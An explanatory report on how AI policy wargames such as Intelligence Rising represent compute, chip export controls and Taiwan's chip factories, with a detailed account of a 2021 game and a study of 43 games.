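# How AI wargames represent computing power and chip supply, and what players on the lagging side do

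## What AI wargames are and how they can represent chips

In a wargame, people play the opposing sides of a conflict, make decisions and face the consequences. The Prussian army developed wargames in the late 18th century to teach strategy, and by the 1960s analysts were using them to play out nuclear catastrophes. AI wargames simulate the race between the United States, China and a handful of companies to build very advanced AI. Players act as presidents, ministers and heads of AI laboratories.

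Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, matters in nearly all of these games. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, and the United States has restricted the sale of such chips to China since October 2022. Designers of AI wargames therefore have to decide how chips help a player and what the player loses under a chip ban. Those decisions most affect the lagging side, the team that is behind in AI, which is usually China.

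### Kinds of exercise

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sorts wargames by how long they take. In a decision game, which lasts an hour or two, participants read a prompt and explain what they would do and why, and their answers generally don't affect the story. In a tabletop exercise, which usually takes several hours, players take roles and respond to a scenario that develops as they act. A full-scale wargame runs for days, occasionally for more than a week, and can need a year of planning and a large staff. Most publicly documented AI exercises are tabletop exercises, although people often call them wargames.

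"Role-play" describes how people take part in an event, however long it lasts. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) defines a role-play game as one in which people assume roles and act out a situation realistically to see where certain strategies might lead. A tabletop exercise is a role-play if someone speaks and decides as China's president, but not if experts discuss a crisis as themselves.

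The person who runs the session is called the facilitator. If the player in charge of China orders spies to steal an American company's best model, someone has to decide whether the theft succeeds. This is called adjudication. The facilitator may judge the attempt, roll dice, or use a table that weighs each side's resources. In larger games, a separate group called a white cell adjudicates, and a designer can also assign the job to an AI system. In the games that Avin and colleagues ran, the facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes using a random number generator, and reported them to the players as "world updates" at the start of the next turn.

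An inject is a piece of news that the organisers write beforehand and give to the players during the exercise, for instance that an earthquake has closed Taiwan's chip factories for six months. Players don't cause these events, so if a chip embargo arrives as an inject, the game can show how they respond to it but not whether any of them would have imposed one.

Universities, policy institutes and forecasting groups run AI exercises. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, built by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere. RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have their own. Avin and colleagues give two purposes for Intelligence Rising: to train AI developers and policy professionals for choices they may face, and to explore possible futures. Exercises can also be used to test policy, but this requires more careful design. Gruetzemacher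 and colleagues draw on a typology by the wargaming researcher Bartels, in which games are used to draw out experts' understanding of a problem, to see how decisions change under different conditions, to find new options, or to judge players' actions against a standard. To learn how an embargo affects Chinese decisions, an organiser would need the kind of game that varies the conditions, with the embargo present in some sessions and absent in others. A training game can be useful without specifying the embargo in detail.

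### The chips and the controls

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures most of the leading AI chips for the companies that design them, chiefly Nvidia. It does so largely in factories in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and high-speed memory that comes mainly from South Korea. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade or a war there would interrupt the supply of new AI chips to almost everyone, which is why Taiwan appears so often in these games. China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, and its own factories, but those factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic products will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

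US export controls cover both chips and the equipment for making them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the controls have kept expanding, though unevenly, since October 2022. A company must apply for a licence to sell a controlled chip to China, and officials start with a presumption of refusal for the most powerful chips.

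Washington made a partial exception in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, set the terms in January (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The bureau now judges applications for chips of the H200's class case by case. A seller may ship to China no more than half the quantity of a given chip that it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

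China also set conditions. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that the first chips had gone to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences, and that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November, after $2.4 billion of sales, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

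Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that they have trained models in data centres in Thailand and Malaysia. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this route. Morrison Foerster explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing. The threshold is roughly 570 of the most powerful chips that the January exception allows. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer is an American company.

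Much depends on enforcement. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that overseas rental would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%. Beijing has so far held back its response. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but warned of countermeasures if Washington goes ahead. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment.

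A real government facing a chip ban can buy the chips that are still legal, smuggle banned ones, rent computing power abroad, make its own chips or retaliate by restricting mineral exports. A player in a wargame has those options only if the rules allow them.

### One embargo under four sets of rules

Take an invented case. The year is 2028, China is behind, and the United States bans all sales of advanced AI chips to China.

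Many designers fold compute into a general research score. Intelligence Rising, for example, has a research capacity score that combines researchers, data and compute. The early version that Avin and colleagues describe was simpler, with each organisation having a pool of AI "talent" and rolling one die for every unit it put into a project. In such a game, an embargo might cut the Chinese players' score from six to four. Hiring engineers abroad or stealing an algorithm may restore the two lost points, and the embargo then has no further effect, because the rules treat people and chips as interchangeable. Smuggling chips is worth trying only if the facilitator will convert them into points. The method's advantage is speed, since newcomers can follow a single number and spend their time negotiating.

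If the game tracks compute as a separate quantity, the same players' sheet lists one million installed chips, with deliveries falling from 400,000 a year to 100,000. Recruiting engineers doesn't change those numbers. The players have to smuggle chips, rent them, expand their own factories, or ration the chips they have between training new models and running existing ones. They can also try to reduce the other side's chip count through sabotage. These choices are closer to the ones a government would face, but the designer has to put a number on the effect of each. If a year of smuggling brings in 20,000 chips, few players will bother, but if it brings in 300,000, it replaces all the lost deliveries and the embargo is bound to fail.

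The scenario text can also fix how much compute each side has. For example, players may read that Washington has banned chip sales and that Chinese laboratories now have a tenth of America's computing power. They may debate whether China would negotiate, threaten Taiwan or step up espionage, and any Chinese team may announce one of these moves, but the figure stays the same because the organisers have already written the next page of the scenario. This format helps organisers put the same situation before several groups of officials and compare their advice, but it cannot show whether China would find a way round the embargo.

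The loosest arrangement handles chips through free-form actions, which players invent and describe in their own words. The players for China hear the embargo announced but are given no numbers. They might write that they will finance data centres in Malaysia through shell companies and stop gallium exports until the ban ends. The facilitator might then rule that the shell companies obtain half the chips China wanted and that American intelligence finds out a year later. Players in the unstructured games of Avin and colleagues did make similar moves, such as investing in AI hardware, scaling it up or interfering with it. Players can try anything they think of in the time allowed. The weak point is the ruling, which Avin and colleagues acknowledge depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model" in those games. A facilitator who believes smuggling is easy will let more chips through the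 embargo than one who believes it is hard, and the players may never learn which the facilitator believed.

Designers mix these methods. For example, a game can keep a fixed score for research but let players attempt anything in diplomacy. The facilitator then has to decide how a diplomatic success, such as a reopened chip supply, affects the research score.

### Stock and flow

Designers of a wargame that counts chips must specify whether they mean the compute stock (the chips already installed) or the compute flow (the new chips that arrive in each period). An embargo stops part of the flow but does not reduce the stock.

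Suppose that the United States has 4 million chips and adds 2 million a year, all made in Taiwan. China has 1 million and adds 400,000 a year, of which it imports 300,000 and makes 100,000 itself. Suppose also that chips don't wear out or improve in quality. After three years, China has 2.2 million chips without an embargo and 1.3 million with one, about 41% fewer. After six months, it has 1.2 million without an embargo and 1.05 million with one, 12.5% fewer.

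If China blockades Taiwan instead, American deliveries stop, China loses its imports, and China's own factories keep working. After three years the United States still has 4 million chips and China has 1.3 million. China has fewer chips than it would have had in peacetime, but it has narrowed the gap, from 22% of the American total to nearly 33%.

A game that tracks only one of the two quantities produces quite different results. The table shows the chips available to each side, in millions, with the United States first.

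| What the game tracks | No action | Embargo on China | Blockade of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and flow, after three years | 10.0 and 2.2 | 10.0 and 1.3 | 4.0 and 1.3 |
| Stock only | 4.0 and 1.0 | 4.0 and 1.0 | 4.0 and 1.0 |
| Flow only, per year | 2.0 and 0.4 | 2.0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.1 |

If compute is only a stock in the game, neither an embargo nor a blockade of Taiwan affects it. A player who understands the rules will not use a turn on an embargo. The lagging side has no chip-related reason to act against Taiwan and would do better to sabotage data centres. If compute is only a flow, the embargo immediately removes three quarters of China's compute, and the blockade puts China ahead of the United States in one move, as though every American data centre had shut down. Players for China who blockade Taiwan in that game may look reckless in the transcript when they have only read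 the rules correctly. Designers who use a general research score can make the same assumption implicitly. If an embargo cuts the score at once, they have treated compute as a flow.

Real export controls mostly restrict the flow of new chips. The January 2026 limit on H200 shipments caps deliveries without removing chips already in use. The November rule also covers data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. They have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Washington is using the future flow of chips to influence who may use part of the existing stock. To let a player do the same, a game would need to track the flow, the stock and who rents from whom.

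The length of the game also affects how much chip supply matters. Avin and colleagues' unstructured games usually ran for four to eight turns of one or two years each, which is long enough for an embargo to have a real effect. In an exercise that covers a few months before the most advanced AI arrives, the chips installed on the first day almost entirely determine how much computing power each side will have. Newer chips do more work than older ones, so over several years a side that misses a delivery loses a larger share of its computing power than of its chips.

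## Intelligence Rising: the rules and one recorded game

In Intelligence Rising, compute is one component of a general research score. The game's designers developed this scoring in stages, starting from a role-play that had no scores.

### From free-form role-play to online game

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's page about the game *Intelligence Rising*. Avin spent the next two years developing the format with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

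The early games had few rules. Players chose their own roles, including presidents, technology executives, generals, health officials, campaigners and UN diplomats. Sometimes the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to work out the role. Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious, so they suggested that about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

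These games had no numerical measure of compute. Avin and colleagues list the hardware supply chain among 21 topics that came up, but they don't describe what players did about it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the many players who neither carried out advanced AI research nor governed it had few useful actions and rarely affected the outcome, so later versions concentrate on two governments and a few AI companies. This makes the game easier to run but leaves out most of the chip industry. Nobody plays Taiwan, the Netherlands or Nvidia, so if the American team wants ASML to stop servicing machines in China, the facilitator has to decide how ASML and the Dutch government respond.

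The designers wrote the first full set of rules in September 2019, at a five-day workshop in Oxford. They created four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Each government team had two players, a president and a defence minister, and each company team had a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory. AI research now followed a technology tree, a chart of possible advances in which teams must finish earlier ones before attempting later ones. Teams moved through the tree by assigning units of "talent" to projects.

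Talent was a reasonable choice of resource in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that leading researchers were then gathering at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and that its breakthroughs attracted more of them. The 2019 rules had no separate resource for compute, which they say has since become a dominant factor in deciding who leads.

After a second workshop in February 2020, the pandemic led the designers to move the game online. They began testing it that April, with the cards on Google Slides and the players talking over Discord, a chat and voice service. They reduced the technology tree to two "lanes", one for language and models of the world, and the other for AI systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. They also added formal win and loss conditions, and "concerns", which are harmful side effects of AI that players can try to reduce. Groups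 started meeting in person again in 2022, often using the same digital cards on their laptops.

The online version kept the single research score, AI talent, but the designers widened its definition. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduced the online version to players, defines AI talent as researchers only. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, looking back on games played between September 2020 and July 2024, also count data and compute. Players who had seen only the slides may not have realised that they could raise the score by buying chips.

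The game has kept changing. A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022, and CSER lists five versions, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for large groups. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which sets out possible government policies on advanced AI, as the technology tree does for research. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, players sat around a table with cards and dice for four to five hours, and the companies in the game could include OpenAI and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

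### How a turn works

The core rules of the online version stayed much the same from September 2020 to July 2024. A game has four to six turns, each representing two years and taking about half an hour.

The teams first plan in private and negotiate with one another. Each team then writes two policy actions in its own words, and at least one must be public. A Chinese team might publicly propose an AI safety treaty while secretly ordering its hackers into Alphabet's network. Each government has only these two actions to manage an economy, an army and an AI race for two years. The designers set the limit to make attention scarce, so a team that uses one action to build chip factories has only one left for everything else.

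Actions draw on four scores. Teams use hard power for military moves, and soft power to persuade others, pass laws and attract researchers. They use cyber power to hack other teams or defend themselves. The fourth score, budget, pays for new staff and for increases in the other scores. When players announce an action, they can say how many points they are committing to it.

Each team also assigns its research capacity to projects, openly or in secret. According to the players' slides, a team must assign all of its capacity every turn, so one that has promised to stop advancing AI must find other work for its researchers, such as safety research or new products.

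Successful projects raise a team's scores. A card for a general language model, for instance, adds a unit of talent. It also unlocks cards for a text-completion product, which adds to the team's budget, and an automated propaganda system, which adds to its soft power. The leading side can therefore turn early successes into more research capacity, which makes it hard for the lagging side to catch up through research alone. The lagging side can still recruit the leader's staff, steal research or try to slow the leader down.

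Teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once, rolling six-sided dice and counting each five or six as a success. If the online version keeps the 2019 rule of one die per unit assigned to a project, the chances of success are as follows.

| Units of research capacity on a project | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least two successes |
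|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |
| 8 | 96% | 80% |

The effect of losing chips depends on the project and the size of the team. Suppose an embargo cuts a Chinese team's research capacity from six to four, and the team puts everything into one project. If the project needs a single success, its chance falls from 91% to 80%, which the players might hardly notice. If it needs two, the chance falls from 65% to 41%. A small team suffers more from the same loss of two units, since a team with only two could then do no research.

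The facilitator then describes what has happened in the world and updates the scores. One of them, global stability, starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when AI causes problems that nobody deals with or when the US and China attack each other. The US holds a presidential election every second turn, but the Chinese team faces no elections. The facilitator decides the US result by rolling a die, taking account of circumstances such as unemployment, the state of the economy and foreign interference.

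The governments also differ in their power over companies. An American team that tries to nationalise an AI company usually has to pass an extra test, which represents opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. Facilitators generally let the Chinese team nationalise Tencent or Baidu, another Chinese technology company, more easily. This can help China even when it is behind in research. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive lead.

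If the teams sign an AI treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it is complying or cheating. The more effort the teams have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat.

A team can win in two ways. The first is to safely develop radically transformative AI, the top level of the technology tree. This can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single system that pursues goals of its own, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together can do a very wide range of work. The second way is open to a team that is behind in AI research and doesn't catch up. It can win by raising its hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget three points above everyone else's and keeping that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if a team develops radically transformative AI without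 adequate safety measures.

### Where chips come in

In the main rules, chips matter only because they add to a team's research capacity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples of how teams try to increase it: Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, the US government issues more visas to AI researchers, Tencent funds university scholarships, and China invests in semiconductor manufacturing. These all add to the same score, so a Chinese team has no particular reason to choose chip manufacturing over scholarships.

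Moves against another team's chips are free-form actions. If China blockades Taiwan, the facilitator decides how much research capacity the American teams lose, how the US responds and how far global stability falls. The game has no table of chip imports, so facilitators rely on their own assumptions. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, the facilitators assumed that TSMC's planned production in Arizona would be running by 2026 or 2027. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later wrote that losing Taiwan's factories could do more damage than their games had suggested, because the Arizona plans were behind schedule and the site would have much less capacity than those factories.

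If the American teams lose research capacity in the same turn as the blockade, the game treats compute as a flow. The facilitator can account for the chips those teams already have by making the loss small, but players would still see only one number change.

The designers later built a separate rule for compute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write, in a single sentence, that they created it at a participant's request because compute had become so important in the game. They don't say how it works or when they introduced it, but it existed by February 2025, when the journal *Futures* accepted their article. The players' slides, CSER's page and Axios's account don't describe the rule either, and its details do not appear to be public.

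It is also unclear how many of the documented games used this rule. In their list of recurring events, Gruetzemacher and colleagues link one Chinese blockade of Taiwan to a "compute" game mechanic and another to free-form actions that change research capacity. They also write that the core rules did not change significantly over the period they studied. Most likely, the compute rule was an optional addition to a few games, or "compute" was shorthand for part of the research score. Without seeing the rule, nobody outside the project can tell whether it counts installed chips, new deliveries or both, or whether it lets China smuggle chips and rent them abroad.

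### A game from 2021

Gruetzemacher ran an online game in early 2021 for five people connected with AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers. Two played the US government, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. Gruetzemacher and three of the players described the game publicly soon afterwards. Alphabet's player worked partly from notes and chat history, and warned that some events might be in the wrong order.

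China started behind in AI but led the US in cyber power by five points to four. Its player had played before and had asked for the role. From the first turn, China made large secret investments in cyber power. It rolled badly in the first two turns, but the investments still brought recurring benefits and eventually gave it a commanding lead.

In public, China spent four points of soft power on an appeal to the US and Alphabet for cooperation. It said that the rapid growth of AI threatened Chinese and world security and that China was behind. It asked them to share intellectual property and their approaches to building AI, and promised to act responsibly in return. If they refused, it said, it would have to concentrate on improving its own AI first. Alphabet was using its research capacity to develop new products and its budget to hire more researchers. It paid little attention to the appeal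 for a turn, then began to focus on safety research and to advertise itself as a responsible company, hoping to attract more talent.

The American team wanted an international institution that would speed up safety research and halt work on more powerful AI. It first proposed only a pledge to publish all safety research. This grew into the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where the players negotiated it. Under it, the US would stop Alphabet from advancing AI capabilities, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would share safety research. The effort took six years of game time.

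China used the negotiations to narrow the gap. It pressed for some of Alphabet's researchers to move to China and Tencent, while Alphabet tried to keep them. China gave up some cyber power to monitor Tencent, because the US wanted evidence that China would enforce the deal. The first draft also included a promise not to hack other countries, which would have reduced China's cyber power by one point. When the American player asked for a revised draft at short notice, China's player left out that promise, and the US signed without noticing.

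Taiwan came up in the game. Chinese military posturing led to a clash in the South China Sea in which each side sank one of the other's ships. Gruetzemacher told the players that the clash ruled out further AI negotiations for the turn, and China backed down. In their accounts, the players don't connect the clash with Taiwan's chip factories.

The American team recognised only after signing that the agreement did not bind companies without a player, such as OpenAI and Sony. The facilitator had these companies continue to advance AI. Tencent and Alphabet spent soft power trying to make them stop, with limited success. Then China came close to winning through its lead in cyber power. The Americans saw that research into autonomous cyber weapons could prevent this, and told Alphabet they would ignore it if the company broke the agreement to do the research.

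Alphabet went further and openly pursued human-level decision-making, the last advance it needed before it could attempt AGI. Its player reasoned that some company would soon develop radically transformative AI, and that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research. The US had already used both its actions for the turn. One of the American players recalled panicking during the roughly two minutes they had to respond.

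China responded with a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters in California, which used three points of hard power. It also used seven points of cyber power to damage the company's servers and block an American military response. Alphabet had only one unit of talent left for its attempt at AGI, so it rolled one die, with a one-in-three chance of success under the usual rule, and failed.

The American team tried to avoid further conflict by offering to accept Chinese leadership, but a dice roll prevented Congress from agreeing. A new populist president, elected amid public anger over the broken agreement, launched nuclear weapons at China to weaken its technology companies and cyber forces. The attack failed because China's cyber power was already widely dispersed. China won, spent years checking the safety of CAIS before fully deploying it, and used it to establish communist rule worldwide.

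### Why China attacked

The reasons China's player gave for choosing cyber power over AI had more to do with the game's scoring than with China. He had planned to build up AI, but changed his mind at the start of the first turn after comparing the scores with the conditions for winning. China already led the US by one point in cyber power, so two more would give it the required three-point lead over its main rival. Winning through AI would have required overtaking Alphabet on the technology tree and then passing a safety test. It was also easier for China to build cyber power without being blamed.

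He also had a personal motive. He expected the other players to be kind people who cared more about safe AI than about winning, and he wanted to show them how a ruthless opponent could exploit that. He succeeded, but he doubted that real Chinese leaders would behave as he had. He thought they would worry less about influence abroad and more about keeping their positions at home.

The attack was as large as it was partly because of the facilitator, Gruetzemacher. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher told him in a private call that other countries would accept military force. The attack shocked Alphabet's player, because companies without a player had done similar research for years and neither government had punished them. Alphabet's player had wanted to work in secret but didn't understand how. Gruetzemacher wrote afterwards that it was too late to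 hide the research once Alphabet had assigned its talent, and that he should have used dice to decide whether the company could keep its project secret. With a different ruling, China might not have known about the project.

The rules also affected the American side. One of its players concluded too late that "another team winning is preferable to everyone losing", and regretted having broken the agreement in order to keep China from winning. He had considered acting on that preference, but felt he ought to play competitively for the sake of the game. He wanted a version in which all the teams could cooperate and win together, which these rules did not allow.

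None of the accounts mentions an attempt to buy, ban, make or smuggle chips. To improve its AI, China asked for researchers and intellectual property, which could help it directly under the rules. The attack on Alphabet's servers was the only move aimed at computing hardware, and Gruetzemacher described the damage from the combined attack as a loss of talent and of the ability to coordinate research. If the rules had scored compute separately, Alphabet might have kept its researchers and tried to rent servers elsewhere, and China would have had to choose between destroying the servers and destroying the research team. The game also took place more than a year before the US controls on AI chips, so the players had no chip embargo to imitate.

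## Intelligence Rising: what happened over 43 games

China's attack on Alphabet in the 2021 game may reflect one competitive player more than how teams usually behave when they fall behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for patterns across 43 games, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Their study appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and in *Futures* in February 2025. Their list of games includes one that Gruetzemacher ran online for a training group on 27 February 2021, very likely the AI Safety Camp game.

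### How the study was made

Three facilitators ran the games, some jointly. Avin took part in 20, Fox in 19 and Gruetzemacher in 15. All three had helped design Intelligence Rising and were authors of the study. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, was not a facilitator. He collected the facilitators' recollections in an orderly way.

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, covering the main events and the prominence of eleven themes, such as military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 games, or 40%, and also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. The three facilitators each listed recurring storylines and lessons, then met to sort them on a virtual whiteboard into twelve groups of recurring events.

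This method identifies memorable events well but is poor at counting them. About 15 games (more if some games had both) had neither a form nor a client report, and the facilitators had to recall some of these games after more than three years. The study therefore contains few numbers for what players did. Phrases such as "often" and "in quite a few games" are the shared impressions of three people who regularly exchanged lessons. They acknowledge that their views are not independent and that they pushed the stories in particular directions, since they designed the game and ruled on its outcomes.

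The 43 games exclude any that used the 2023 policy tree, which keeps the rules roughly constant across the set. The study's "most recent games" are therefore the most recent ones under the older rules.

### Who played

Universities hosted seven games, and think tanks or other non-profits hosted another seven. Student groups and training programmes outside universities hosted six each, conferences five, AI companies four, academic groups three and insurance companies two. The remaining three games were for other groups. The facilitators ran 21 of the games in the UK, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, one in France, one in Singapore and eight entirely online.

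Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. The conference games had 20 to 60 players and were all held at meetings of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so. The players therefore knew much more about AI than most people do. But the authors describe them as mainly young, educated and affluent Europeans and North Americans, so few of those who played China are likely to have had first-hand knowledge of its government.

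### Research capacity and chip supply

Teams hoarded research capacity, as the rules encouraged them to. Companies used many of their actions to recruit researchers or poach them from each other. Compute became "highly contentious" in most games, according to the authors.

The paper cites China's investment in chip manufacturing as an example of this hoarding, but doesn't report in how many games it happened, how much research capacity it added or how soon. The delay matters because a game lasts only four to six turns. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that it takes more than five years to develop a new chip technology, prepare the factories and reach high-volume production. At that pace, a programme that China began in the first turn would deliver its first chips in the third turn at best. The designers also deliberately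 made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, which leaves even less time for a new factory to be useful. If a facilitator raised China's score in the same turn as the investment, chip factories would be a much better investment in the game than they are for a real government.

Disruptions to chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it. In the paper's example, China blocks Taiwan's chip exports and American companies' research slows. The US responds, and global stability falls even though the fighting doesn't spread.

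The rules make this result likely. If a blockade cuts Alphabet's research capacity from six units to four, a project that needs two successes in the same turn takes about five years on average instead of about three. To stop the project, the facilitator would have to take away nearly all of Alphabet's capacity. A real blockade would probably also slow AI research rather than stop it, at least at first, because American data centres would keep the chips they already had.

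A blockade may do more damage by reducing trust than by cutting off chips. In the paper's example of a typical game, global stability has dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unsolved problems with AI and hostile acts between the US and China. With stability already that low, a blockade late in the game can bring all the teams close to defeat, including the one that ordered it.

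The study does not list an American ban on chip sales to China among its recurring events, although 17 of the 43 games took place after the US introduced its controls in October 2022. Players may have treated the controls as part of the background. American teams also had only two policy actions per turn and, according to the authors, were often preoccupied with elections. The study contains almost no evidence on how a Chinese team responds to an embargo. Its evidence on chip supply comes mostly from games in which China cut off the United States.

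### Whether Taiwan decided games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues headed one of their twelve groups "Taiwan often comes up but is not determinative". They explain that military force often plays no major role until the end of a game. When a team does use force earlier, it is usually over Taiwan, and the effect is important but generally not a "game changer". At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan in "around a third of the most recent games". They describe the Chinese military invading and taking over TSMC's factories.

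The heading describes the game's outcome, while the figure of a third refers to China's motive. China can invade Taiwan for its chip factories and still lose the race, or win the race for other reasons.

The statements also cover different sets of games. The paper doesn't define "most recent", but its list has four games from 2024, 15 since the start of 2023 and 17 since the US controls began. A third of these would be about one, five or six games respectively. Even six games is only 14% of the 43, so the seizure of TSMC could have been fairly common towards the end and still rare over the whole period. The 2021 game, in which chips played no visible part, is consistent with this.

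According to the authors, the seizure of TSMC sets American and other Western AI companies back "significantly", and it sometimes also adds to China's compute, if China manages to restart the factories. In a close race, a change that large should decide the winner fairly often, but the authors don't report who won these games. If it rarely did, one possible explanation is that a theft or an attack in the last turn could outweigh several years of advantage in chips. Another is that the facilitators were too lenient about the loss of Taiwan.

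They also had to decide whether China could restart the factories at all. TSMC told investors in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it buys specialty chemicals and gases, including helium and hydrogen, from suppliers in several regions. During the Middle East crisis that spring, Taiwan's government was working to secure further shipments of natural gas to keep the island's power supply stable. An occupying army would have to keep these imports flowing and the engineers working. A facilitator who assumes it could do so gives China a strong reason to invade.

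### What has happened in Arizona

The games assumed a date of 2026 or 2027 for TSMC's production in Arizona. In the published article, the facilitators concede that this was too early and expect 2028 instead.

Events since then have partly supported their original assumption. TSMC (2022) had planned to start production at its first Arizona factory in 2024 and at its second, which would use a more advanced process, in 2026. The first has been in high-volume production since late 2024. The second was delayed to 2028, probably the date the authors had in mind. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that TSMC had moved it up to the second half of 2027 at the urging of American customers, and that was still the target in December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC expects the third factory to reach volume production by the end of the decade, and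 it broke ground on the fifth on 4 December.

The authors' broader worry, that losing Taiwan would hurt more than it did in their games, still looks justified because of packaging. After a factory makes the silicon for an AI chip, another plant has to package it with high-speed memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reports that TSMC's Arizona plant makes silicon for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in volume, but that every piece still goes to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC only began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. If China seized the Taiwanese plants in a game set this year, Arizona could keep making silicon, but American companies would struggle to turn it into finished AI chips.

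Taiwan will remain important after these plants open. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* puts Arizona's share of TSMC's most advanced capacity at around 30% once all the company's announced factories are complete. TSMC is also building 13 advanced manufacturing and packaging plants in Taiwan, where it introduces each new generation of chips first. Facilitators of future games could reasonably make the loss of Taiwan less severe in the 2030s than in the 2020s, but they would have little reason to treat it as minor.

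### How often the main events occurred

The lagging side was usually China, though the paper doesn't give a count. According to the paper, American companies tended to reach radically transformative AI first when both governments left the companies alone. Chinese teams had to overcome an American advantage in talent. But in some games, the US and either Alphabet or Microsoft were behind.

The table shows how often the main events happened, sometimes quoting the authors. Only one entry comes close to giving a number.

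| Event | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets | "one of the most common things seen in all games" |
| Governments race each other by backing their companies | "most games" |
| Governments race each other directly, often after nationalising companies | "a large minority of games" |
| China acts against Taiwan mainly because of compute | "around a third of the most recent games" |
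| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | "quite a few games" |
| A team uses nuclear weapons | "a few games" |
| The teams agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly | "few games" |
| A lead in cyber power ends the game early | "not frequent" |
| A team delays its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern | none |

The theft entry could mean that every game included a theft, or that theft was among the most frequent events across all the games. Either way, theft was far more common than an attack on Taiwan.

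### Stealing from the leader and attacking it

Governments spied more than companies did, but both used cyber power for it. In the paper's examples, the Chinese government secretly breaks into Alphabet's systems to watch its research and copy the results, and bribes Chinese nationals who work at Western AI companies. American teams did similar things when they had a reason to. In another example, the US government and Microsoft attack a secret Tencent project.

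Theft suits the lagging side because a single success can cancel a lead built over the whole game. Late in the game, the authors write, it was "surprisingly common" for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The research leaders sometimes combined their cyber power to defend themselves, but they could still lose the dice roll. If the theft succeeded in the final turn, they had no time to respond. Players who had neglected security were frequently taken by surprise at this stage. More than one team often reached radically transformative AI in the last turn, so a team could be behind for most of the game and still finish level.

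A team that steals a model avoids the computing needed to train it, but still needs chips to run it at scale. A single research score does not distinguish between the two, so a Chinese team with few chips could get as much out of a stolen system as Alphabet could, unless the facilitator stepped in. The games may therefore overstate how far theft can make up for a shortage of compute.

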